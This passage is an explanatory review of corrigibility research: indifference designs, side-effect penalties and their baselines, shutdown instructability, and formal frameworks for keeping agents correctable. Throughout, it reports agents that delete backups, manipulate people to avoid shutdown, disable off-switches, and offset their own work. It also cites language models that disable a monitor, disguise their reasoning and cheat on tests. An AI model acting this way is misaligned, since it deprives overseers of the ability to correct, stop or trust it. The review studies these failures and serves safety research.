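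Bombs are an extreme case, but people who repair a system often bypass its software. Suppose that when the company wants a reversal and the order doesn't go through, the engineers restore the old copy by hand. In the case without an order, the agent still expects the company to want a reversal one time in five.

Keeping the copy: 0.8 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.2 × 8 = 7.36

Deleting the copy: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0

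The agent deletes the copy after all. It would do better to encrypt the copy so that only an official order releases it, which brings the value back to 8.8. It would then be ready for the official repair while guarding against any other repair. If encryption is impossible, a chance of just over 11 per cent that the engineers would intervene manually is enough to make the agent delete the copy.

### No reason to inform anyone

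Neither design gives the agent a reason to tell its principal what went wrong. An indifferent agent gains nothing by hiding or reporting a fault, so it will not write a report if doing so takes any effort. A causally indifferent agent may even prefer not to report it, because a report could lead the engineers to restore the records by hand.

Carey and Everitt built a small model in which both designs fail in this way. A person is equally likely to want an AI shut down or left running. The AI can manipulate the person, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown that they want. If manipulation helps the AI even slightly with its ordinary task, both designs manipulate the person and then fully obey whatever instruction they receive. The person ends up with −1/4 on average, whereas shutting the AI down at once would give 0. Causal indifference removes the neglect of backups and the problem with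 subagents, but it only changes the false belief and leaves the silence as it was.

### Three later designs

The table below applies these two designs and three later ones to the records example. The last column shows whether each design can handle an order to reverse past work, as opposed to an order to stop or change goals.

| Design | What happens to the old copy | Order to reverse past work |
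|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent deletes it | The agent obeys but does not prepare |
| Causal indifference | The agent keeps it if the weight is above 1/9 | The agent obeys and prepares, but may block repairs by hand |
| Holtman's safety layer | The agent keeps it if deletion would push the value of repair below a threshold | Covered if the designers write a suitable repair utility |
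| Hudson's corrigibility transformation | The agent deletes it | Covered only as a change of goal |
| Thornley's same-length preferences | The agent deletes it | Not covered |

Holtman tested designs on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step the agent can either build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to hasten or delay an order to stop making petrol cars. A petrol car is worth 2 before the order and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. Without compensation, the agent lobbies for delay. Holtman's safety layer calculates the compensation when the order comes, as the difference in the value of the agent's possible futures from then on under its two utility functions. With this compensation, the agent stops lobbying.

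This also reduces the gambling. Holtman offered several agents a bet that would either double one step's production or reduce it to nothing, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent based on the formula by Soares and colleagues took the bet at every probability of winning tested, down to 0.3, while Holtman's agent took it only at 0.5 or above, where the odds alone justified it.

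With the initial layer, the agent neglected equipment that it would need only after the order. In one run, it refused to give up a single car at step 3 to stop a process that would later disable electric-car production. Holtman therefore added a requirement that the agent maintain whatever it needs to carry out the order with at least minimal success. A penalty of 10,000 enforces this requirement whenever the value the agent could achieve after an order falls below a threshold of 5. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car. It also chose a second assembly line that it could stop over an equally cheap one that it could not stop.

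With U_R as the utility after the order, the penalty keeps the agent from deleting the old copy of the records. Deletion would lower the value of repair from 8 to 0, and no plausible saving on storage would outweigh a penalty of 10,000. But as long as that value stays above the threshold, the agent has no reason to care how good the repair would be. It would thin the backup until a restoration was worth only 5.5 if doing so saved a little space.

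Another weakness is that the agent gains if the estimate of what it could achieve after the order is too low, because the compensation subtracts that estimate. Holtman found that the agent would build a device that would sabotage electric-car production only in the hypothetical future used for the estimate, and revised the formula to remove this incentive. A repair agent would have a similar motive to make repairs look less promising than they are.

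The order in Holtman's example changes what the factory makes next but does not affect the petrol cars already built. The mathematics also allows a utility function that rewards undoing earlier work, but someone would have to write it before knowing what will go wrong. Holtman suggests that the order should make the agent accept new instructions, which can then describe the steps needed. This suits repair better, but it makes the threshold harder to define, because the agent must preserve the means to follow instructions that nobody has written yet.

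In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson first gives the agent the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. Hudson then scores each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent maximises only this immediate score. Since it can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent updates in another way, and the bonus leads it to accept them.

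Suppose the repair order is an update that changes the agent's goal to restoring the records. If the agent accepts updates, keeping the copy scores 9 + δ and deleting it scores 10 + δ. The agent therefore deletes the copy, then willingly adopts a goal it can no longer achieve. The incentive to delete is stronger if the engineers restore the records themselves, because the agent couldn't stop them by refusing an update to its goal. Keeping the copy then scores only 7.2 + δ, and the agent has as strong a reason to delete it as a plain maximiser has.

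Hudson tested the transformation in two simple grid worlds and on language models. In the first grid world, an agent had to cross tiles that might trigger a shutdown, and could press buttons to disable them. It was meant to disable the unauthorised shutdown signal but accept the authorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, but agents almost never did if they were trained in the standard way, rewarded for updates, or forced to accept them. In the second grid world, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that told them to leave unripe fruit alone. Agents trained with the transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, though those given large rewards for accepting updates did about as well.

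The language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the prompt told three models simply to pass the tests and let them disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent under the first prompt. The transformation thus reduced resistance to correction but did not reduce cheating, and none of the tests asked a model to undo anything. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update.

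An extension of the transformation penalises every action that creates an incorrigible subagent. The same method could protect backups. Both uses require a list of the forbidden actions, and Hudson leaves to later work a full definition of which actions create new agents.

Thornley proposes an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent has no preference for a longer life, and so no reason to use resources to resist shutdown. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds, with a reward that encouraged them to choose at random between the available lengths. The agents learned to do so almost perfectly, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

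A repair order need not change how long the course of events lasts. A year in which the company restores its old records is as long as a year in which the conversion stands, so the agent can prefer the second. It then compares 7.2 with 10, as the plain maximiser does, and deletes the copy. If the course of events ends when the agent shuts down, the company could switch the agent off and then restore the records without resistance. But that works only if the copy still exists, and for any given length the agent does better by deleting it.

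### What readiness costs

Thorstad argues that the same-length design imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In one example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained for same-length preferences presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Its official usefulness score is still perfect, because the score compares it only with the best agent of the same lifespan. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Hudson adds that the design does not ensure corrigibility either, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

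Thorstad also questions whether the danger justifies such a sacrifice. One formal argument that agents will resist shutdown assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, so its training gives no evidence of how it will act in new situations. Thorstad objects that modern models do generalise, and that a model which would not steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour requests to undo changes to documents may well honour a request to undo changes to a database. However, Thorstad's argument concerns shutdown under the threat of existential catastrophe, while most repairs concern ordinary errors, for which a modest sacrifice may be easier to justify.

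An agent that keeps the old copy of the records loses 1 in the four cases out of five in which no order comes and gains 8 in the fifth, an average gain of 0.8. This assumes that U_R reflects what a restoration is worth to the company. On these figures, if the company orders a reversal less than one time in nine, keeping the copy loses more than it gains on average, and a design that always keeps it leaves the company worse off.

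## Side-effect penalties and the incentive to undo

Penalties for deleting a backup and utility functions that reward repair protect only what their designers thought to include. A side-effect penalty is more general because it reduces an agent's reward for any change the agent makes to its surroundings. The agent therefore makes a change only if the task reward outweighs the penalty. Such an agent might keep a backup because deleting it would be a change. It might also repair what it has broken, to bring the world back towards an earlier state. Whether it does so depends on the baseline, the state of the world against which the penalty measures change.

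Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β scales the penalty for that movement. Only the balance between reward and penalty separates intended effects from side effects. The reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the extra reward for taking a shortcut across a room should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

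### Measuring change

The simplest measure of side effects is how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. But the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. If the task requires an irreversible step, the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep any other damage repairable.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, takes account of every state the world could be in:

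d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

N is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. If the quickest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. If there is no route, R is 0. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to possible states.

Suppose a world contains only a vase, which the agent can break or mend in one step, and γ is 0.9. Breaking the vase lowers the agent's access to the intact state from 1 to 0.9 and doesn't reduce its access to the broken state, so the penalty is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. If nobody could mend the vase, the penalty would be ½ × 1 = 0.5. With γ at 1, breaking a mendable vase incurs no penalty, however long mending takes, so the undiscounted version gives an agent a reason to keep repair possible but no reason to carry it out.

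Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), considers goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, often random ones, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method assumes that designers will sometimes misstate a goal and correct it later. An agent that can still pursue many random goals can probably also pursue the right one.

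*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that five random goals were enough in small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single auxiliary goal that the agent learned by exploring. On one task, the agent caused 39 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary agent did and earned 11 per cent more reward. On another, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. These tests measured how much damage agents avoided, not whether they repaired any.

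### Three baselines

Both measures can use any of three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The never-acted baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now, but had done nothing at this step.

The starting state corresponds to the narrower legal definition of restitution, and the never-acted baseline to the broader one.

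A simplified penalty shows how they differ. An episode lasts ten steps, and after each step the agent loses one point if the vase is intact in the actual world but broken in the baseline, or the reverse. In the first two rows of the table, the agent knocks a vase off a shelf at step 1. In the last two, the vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent's task is to lift it off at step 1. If the agent mends the vase or puts it back on the belt, it does so at step 3. A vase put back on the belt falls and breaks at once.

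| Behaviour | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase and leaving it | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Breaking a vase and mending it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescuing a vase and leaving it safe | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The starting-state baseline gives the right incentives in all four cases because only the agent and the belt change the vase, but it fails when other people act. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a belt carries a sushi dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible and moves the world away from its starting state, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. An agent that repaired records using this baseline would also erase everything customers had entered since the starting state.

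The never-acted baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It also rewards repair, since mending the vase reduces the penalty by eight points. But putting the rescued vase back also reduces the penalty by eight points, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. The agent undoes the effects of its own action, including the wanted ones, to reduce the penalty.

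Offsetting occurred in experiments where an agent received a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt. With discounted relative reachability and a baseline in which the agent never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back. With the undiscounted version, it did not put the vase back, because removing it was reversible and so carried no penalty to offset. For the same reason, an agent with the undiscounted version would not repair a broken vase that could be repaired.

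### What the stepwise baseline gives up

The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. Putting the rescued vase back is a second change, which raises the total penalty from 1 to 2, so the agent leaves the vase where it is safe. But mending a broken vase also raises the total from 1 to 2, because the broken vase has become part of the baseline and mending it counts as another change.

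In Turner's comparison of designs on five grid worlds, the full version of attainable utility preservation, with the stepwise baseline, gave the best outcome in all five. The same agent with the never-acted baseline failed only the test for offsetting. These results favor the stepwise baseline, but none of the five worlds tested whether an agent would repair damage it had done.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it does not penalise an action more than once or penalise doing nothing. But the repeated penalty gave the agent a reason to repair damage. If the agent is penalised only once for breaking a vase, it gains nothing by repairing it.

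Exempting inaction from the penalty causes another problem. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Likewise, an agent that stops halfway through converting a database may corrupt everything, so any lesser damage seems no worse than the default.

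The stepwise baseline does help discourage an agent from obstructing repairs by others, which is one part of cooperation. If engineers are about to restore some records, the baseline includes the restoration, so blocking it counts as a change. However, the penalty may have to count gains in the agent's options as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps more options than it would have had, and a penalty that counts only losses does not discourage this. In Turner's tests, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch, while an agent penalized for both left it alone. But counting gains also discourages useful changes.

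### The open door

Two years later, the same group recommended returning to the never-acted baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Designers can make a stepwise penalty account for delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more after each action. In the simulation, opening the door leads to a broken vase, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door takes an extra step without cancelling any of the penalty. The agent therefore leaves the door open and goes to the shop.

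In the never-acted baseline, the agent stays at home, the door stays closed and the vase survives. The agent is therefore still penalized for leaving the door open after the vase breaks, which gives it a reason to close the door. To prevent unwanted offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest changing the task reward so that the agent receives it for every state in which the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting the vase off the belt.

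The table shows why this works. The agent earns r for each step the vase is safe and loses β for each point of penalty.

Rescuing the vase and leaving it safe: 10r − 10β

Rescuing the vase and putting it back: 2r − 2β

Doing nothing: 0

If r is greater than β, the agent does best to rescue the vase and leave it safe. If r is smaller, it does best to do nothing. It never gains by rescuing the vase and then putting it back.

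But this reward gives the agent a reason to obstruct the owner, because the agent now has a lasting state of the world to protect. If the owner later puts the vase back on the belt, the agent loses r − β for each remaining step, a positive amount whenever the rescue was worth making.

The reward also has to cover every effect the principal wants to keep. Suppose a company rewards an agent for each day its records stay converted, and the new format lets staff answer customers twice as fast. If the penalty counts every difference from the world in which the agent never acted, it counts the faster answers too. The reward does not cover them, so the agent could gain by slowing the staff down.

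Working out what would have happened without the agent is also difficult. If visitors to a room knock over a vase one time in ten, the agent should compare its effects with what this visitor would have done, not with an average over all visitors. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. It also gets harder with time, because after a year of work the agent would largely be guessing what the world would be like if it had never acted.

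The 2020 paper's own method rewards an agent for remaining able to reach possible future goals that would also have been reachable by default. In deterministic worlds, it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In the sushi restaurant, a learned version of the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the hardest puzzle, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The experiments did not include the open door, so only the argument supports closing it.

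### How much a way back is worth

Turner's thesis also proves that keeping the starting state within reach limits the cost of a mistaken goal. It measures this cost as proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that the agent loses:

regret = (V_best − V_actual) / (V_best − V_worst)

If nobody ever corrects the agent, and the right goal might be either some goal or its exact opposite, no behaviour can guarantee a regret below one half. For example, behaviour with a regret of 0.3 for one goal has a regret of 0.7 for its opposite.

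Now suppose that people correct the agent after t steps, and that it can then certainly return to the starting state within k steps. Whatever the right goal is, the regret is at most:

1 − γ^(t + k)

Here γ is again the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. The corrected agent can always go back to the start and do everything right from there. At worst, it loses the value of the first t + k steps, and the bound is those steps' share of the total value.

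With γ at 0.99, regret is at most 14 per cent if the correction comes after 10 steps and the return takes 5. If nobody notices the mistake until step 100, the limit rises to 65 per cent. Delays in discovery and in undoing count equally, so an agent that hides an error for 90 steps weakens the guarantee as much as one that makes the return 90 steps longer.

The result assumes what Turner calls perfect corrigibility: the supervisor can replace the agent's behaviour with any other, including the best one for the right goal. Turner describes this as optimistic and sets aside agents that avoid correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. The return must also be certain and restore everything the right goal depends on. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes that irreversible processes often make it impossible to preserve access to the starting state. If the agent has to make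 an irreversible choice at its first step, the worst case can remain a total loss. The bound therefore gives designers a reason to preserve repairability, but it assumes that the agent will cooperate.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model a similar situation as a game in which a human reveals the true goal at some later time. If the human has a fixed chance p of doing so at each step, the agent should meanwhile maximise:

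(1 − p) × (average reward now) + p × (average value attainable once it knows the goal)

The averages cover all the goals the human might have. An agent that follows this rule accepts some loss to keep its options open, and accepts more when correction is likely. The agent's actions do not affect when the correction comes, so, as under causal indifference, it cannot gain by delaying the correction. The paper warns that this may fail when people share an environment with the agent, because the agent might prevent them from correcting it.

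### Agents that learn to reset

Robotics researchers have trained agents to return to the starting state for a more practical reason. A robot has to attempt a task many times to learn it, and someone usually has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do the task and another, the reset policy, to undo it. The agent also learned to estimate how well the reset policy would do from each state, and it aborted an attempt when the estimate suggested its next action would be irreversible. This greatly reduced the number of manual resets.

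Recent systems pursue the same goal in other ways. *ReBound* (2026) trains a vehicle to drive fast, and a fixed reset controller takes over after a collision. The controller returns control once the vehicle has avoided further collisions for a set number of steps. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), vision-language models run a robot's practice without outside resets.

These methods depend on the world being reversible. For *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks in which they could enlarge the region from which an agent cannot return. To label a state as recoverable or not, they saved the simulation, searched for a way back and restored the saved state. In a navigation task with the largest trap, nearly every run with the Leave no Trace method ended inside the trap. When they kept the layout but made the trap weak enough to escape, no run ended there. In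 another task, a robot arm trained without outside resets left objects beyond its reach in 10 per cent of runs when its targets were far from the table's edge, and in 95 per cent when the targets were close to the edge.

Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a safety shield that stepped in before an irreversible failure. It could accurately predict which states were recoverable, but like abortable plans, it was mostly useful before the error, when the agent could still avoid the trap.

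Unlike a repair, a learned reset aims to restore the starting state, so it removes the result of a successful attempt along with any mess. This is useful in practice sessions, where the robot has to start again, but a deployed agent that did the same would be offsetting its own work.

### Which effects to reverse

Neither kind of penalty gives an agent a reason to disclose an error. A report changes what people do next, which can count as a side effect. An agent might therefore mend a broken vase in secret under the never-acted baseline, or leave it broken and say nothing under the stepwise baseline. This is one reason to combine a low-impact term with separate terms for obedience and honesty, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does.

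A more basic problem is that a penalty doesn't specify which effects the principal wants reversed. The agent saves the same eight points by mending the broken vase as by putting the rescued one back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that undoing an effect is desirable only if the effect is not part of the objective. They specify the objective in advance with a state-based reward, but principals usually order repairs because the objective was wrong or the agent carried it out badly.

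A repair order would supply the missing information, but neither formula includes a term for one. With the never-acted baseline, the agent may, without being asked, reverse a conversion that the company was happy with. With the stepwise baseline, it waits, but then treats the ordered reversal as a new change. It will carry out the order only if the company offers a reward greater than the penalty, which is likely to grow with the size of the mess.

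## Definitions that require an agent to keep its actions correctable

Side-effect penalties have no term for a repair order. Researchers can instead define correctability directly and study how an agent with that property would behave, rather than hoping that an agent that avoids change will stay correctable. Carey and Everitt defined it for shutdown. Harms proposed making it an agent's only goal, and Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, split it into ranked goals that take priority over the agent's task.

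### Shutdown instructability

In Carey and Everitt's model, an agent acts, may receive a request to shut down, and then acts again. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. H = 0 means that the human has requested a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- The agent is obedient, which means that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever someone requests a shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down. The "do" sets the request from outside, so the condition also covers requests that nobody would make in practice.
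- The agent ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping is better, on average, than continuing.
- The agent is cautious, which means that E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting it down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt proved that a human never loses, on average, by using such an agent. If stopping is better than continuing, the vigilant human requests a shutdown, the obedient agent complies, and the human gets the value of stopping. In every other situation the human gets at least that value, whether or not they make the request. Averaging over all situations gives:

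E[U] ≥ E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

The second inequality, the caution condition, closes a loophole. Suppose an agent deletes each old customer record as it converts it. Halfway through, the company realises that the new format is worse. Finishing would leave the company at −5, but stopping would leave it at −20, with its records split between two systems. The agent would have obeyed any request to stop, but it has made itself indispensable, so a vigilant company lets it finish and loses 5. To be cautious, the agent would have to leave the company a fallback at every stage, such as the old records.

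Vigilance bears on disclosure because an agent that hides a fault may prevent a request to stop, but it does not require full disclosure. Suppose again that one conversion in five is corrupt, that a corrupt conversion is worth −20 and a sound one 9, and that stopping is worth 0. If the agent reports nothing, continuing is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2 on average. A company that lets the agent continue is therefore still vigilant, although a report would raise the average value to 7.2. Vigilance would require the company to stop every conversion it knew nothing about only if more than about 31 per cent of conversions were corrupt.

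The definition also protects only the decision about shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that the agent could still influence people's moods, preferences and other instructions if it does enough good to make up for it. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. An agent could likewise persuade a company not to make a repair and still be shutdown instructable.

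An agent might instead work out for itself when it should shut down. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment, and show that it gives people less control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but still shuts down whenever that would be better for the user. It would fail a user who came to want the chatbot simply to obey, while an obedient agent that ensures vigilance would still serve that user. The same objection applies to an agent that repairs whatever it judges to be an error and ignores what its principal says about it.

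The model ends once the agent has shut down or carried on. Carey and Everitt restricted it to one yes-or-no instruction partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. But the damage it has done remains, and nobody in the model can order a repair. The caution condition limits this damage only on average. If shutting an agent down leaves the company 5 better off nine times in ten and 40 worse off the tenth time, the average is a gain of 0.5, so the agent meets the condition.

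One could add a later repair order to the model. If obedience then required every repair to succeed, the agent could never do anything irreversible. A weaker rule, modelled on caution, would require only that the company be no worse off on average after the repair than at the neutral level.

Either rule would be hard to apply, because caution and vigilance both refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the rules by training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and by penalising side effects to encourage caution. Such penalties bring back the problem of choosing a baseline.

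### Correction as the only goal

Potham and Harms want a model's only overriding goal to be empowering its principal. Harms argues that any other goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction, and that separate fixes for shutdown, honesty and subagents may not work together. An agent with this goal would convert records only because its principal told it to, and it would obey because ignoring instructions would reduce the principal's power to correct it.

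Harms explains the idea through short stories about Cora, a fictional AI servant, and her principal, Prince. In one story, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. Prince can relight the candle if she is wrong to put it out, but nobody can restore the wax that burns if she is wrong to leave it lit. She puts it out and then tells Prince, in case he needed it lit at that time. If he did, nobody can undo the interruption, and Cora would have had to ask him first to know he needed the candle.

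In another story, Cora is painting Prince's car when he tells her to go into a coma. Stopping at once might spill paint, so she starts to put the brushes away and asks whether she should stop immediately or clean up first. Soares and colleagues' construction site example raises the same question on a larger scale. Cora does not need a fixed definition of "shut down" because she lets Prince choose. When there is no mess to prevent, she shuts down without protest, since any urge to argue might come from a flaw.

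The stories also cover errors that the agent does not notice. While tidying, Cora throws away a crumpled sheet of paper, and an hour later Prince angrily shows it to her and asks whether she threw away his notes. She admits it, offers to explain her reasoning, and says truthfully that she did not crumple the paper. Prince could recover the notes because Cora had decided to begin with reversible changes, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of burning it.

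Cora treats creating other agents as especially risky. When Prince asks her to build a computer-chip factory and copy herself to speed up the work, she resists at first, because any flaw in her could spread to the copies. Once she is sure Prince understands the risk, she makes the copies and tests each one for general flaws and for corrigibility to Prince. She runs these tests because making a copy that Prince cannot correct would be a failure at her only goal, whereas a utility-indifferent agent would skip them if they took any time or resources.

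Reversibility is only a consequence of this goal, so Cora will do something irreversible if Prince orders it and understands what it means. Some readers have objected that the stories describe separate virtues. Harms accepts that an agent trained on such examples would at first learn a jumble of rules, and that getting it to settle on one goal would be hard.

### A formal measure and its faults

Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically, starting from the principal's power. People have power if acting on their own values gets them better results, judged by those values, than acting on other values would. To measure this, Harms draws two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed distribution:

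power = E[v(outcome if the person has values v′ but acts on v)] − E[v(outcome if the person has values v′ and acts on v′)]

In Harms's example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time and otherwise one of the other two at random, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Orders based on random values would give her 13.3, so her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always bring what she orders raise it to about 57. But if they read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, her power is 0. By the same measure, an agent that silently made every repair its principal wanted would leave the principal with no power over repairs.

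An agent's corrigibility is then how much it increases the principal's power, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by a similarity score. The score is 1 if the agent leaves the principal's values as they would otherwise have been, and falls towards 0 the more it changes them.

Harms later found that an agent can score higher on the formula by causing disaster. The formula subtracts its second term, which describes people acting on their own values, as they normally do. Suppose values range from −100 to 100. A powerful agent that always does what people ask scores about 100 − 0 = 100, because an outcome chosen to suit v′ is worth about 0 under the unrelated values v. If it instead obeys only people whose actions do not match their values, and ruins the world for everyone else, it scores 100 − (−100) = 200. Such an agent would restore a company's records if the company gave the order by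 mistake, but wreck them if the company really wanted them restored.

Harms now regards the formula as a warning. Dropping the second term would remove the incentive to ruin the world, but an agent given an unclear instruction might gather power for the purposes that most values favour.

The formula has other faults that matter for repair. It has no term for warning the principal about an outcome they did not foresee, although Cora gives such warnings constantly. It also handles changes of mind badly, and a repair order is often a change of mind. If the formula gives equal weight to the principal at every moment, no later order can cancel an early order to make paperclips. Harms suggests giving more weight to the present, but has not settled how.

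Harms still prefers corrigibility to other goals for an advanced AI. One reason was the hope that people could gradually correct an almost corrigible agent, but Harms has since acknowledged that removing even a small flaw might require a very different agent. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down research on AI capabilities would be much wiser.

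### Five ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi keeps the ordinary task but puts it last. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in order of decreasing weight:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the agent's action leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
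3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is 0 if the action does not affect how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, and negative otherwise.
5. Task usefulness is the ordinary reward, which has to stay within fixed limits.

The weights must be far enough apart that a lower goal cannot outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task score ranges from −1 to 1 and an irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least half a point. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acted without approval would lose 20 points on deference and could gain at most 19 from truthfulness, caution and the task combined.

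Nayebi's main theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. With suitable weights, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth and avoid side effects. The agent maximises its task reward only once it has met these requirements.

Another theorem covers many rounds, imperfectly learned scores and agents that create others with the same five goals. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. But its conditions are very strict. One of the safety margins is at most α₄, the weight on caution, and must exceed:

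2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ)

Here B is the bound on the task score and γ is the discount factor. Because the first three weights are larger than α₄, this expression is greater than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. At that discount factor, the agent gives a result two steps away less than 1/80 of the weight of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so the theorem guarantees little about errors that are discovered late.

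Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if the program eventually halts. A general test for corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, and people may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. But a company that wants to let a hacked agent back into its database cannot rely on a general test to show that the agent will never violate corrigibility.

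The framework in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* discourages repair, although one version of the paper calls it the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The caution score compares each action with doing nothing from the present state, so existing damage is part of the baseline, as with a stepwise penalty. With the weights above, a restoration that lowers the caution score by half a point loses 2.5 points, while even the most useful task can gain only 2. The agent would therefore rather propose something that leaves the damage in place. The deference score does not solve this, because it rewards waiting for a reply to the agent's own proposal but not following an order to do something else.

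The framework also does not require disclosure. An agent that stays silent gets the full score for truthfulness because it has said nothing false. The proof that people benefit from the agent assumes that they are vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that they are.

### Help from a faulty agent

Harms wants agents to help actively with their own correction, but others prefer them to be passive. An agent that needs correction has a flaw, and the flaw may also affect its help. If an agent corrupted dates because it misread their format, it may misread them again during the repair. The agent could also predict which repair its principal would order and make that repair without asking, which would take the decision away from the principal even if the prediction was right.

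Harms replies that a passive agent would not report a broken stop button, so people could gradually lose control without noticing. GPT-3, an early language model, was correctable because its developers could change it, but it did not look for its own flaws and report them.

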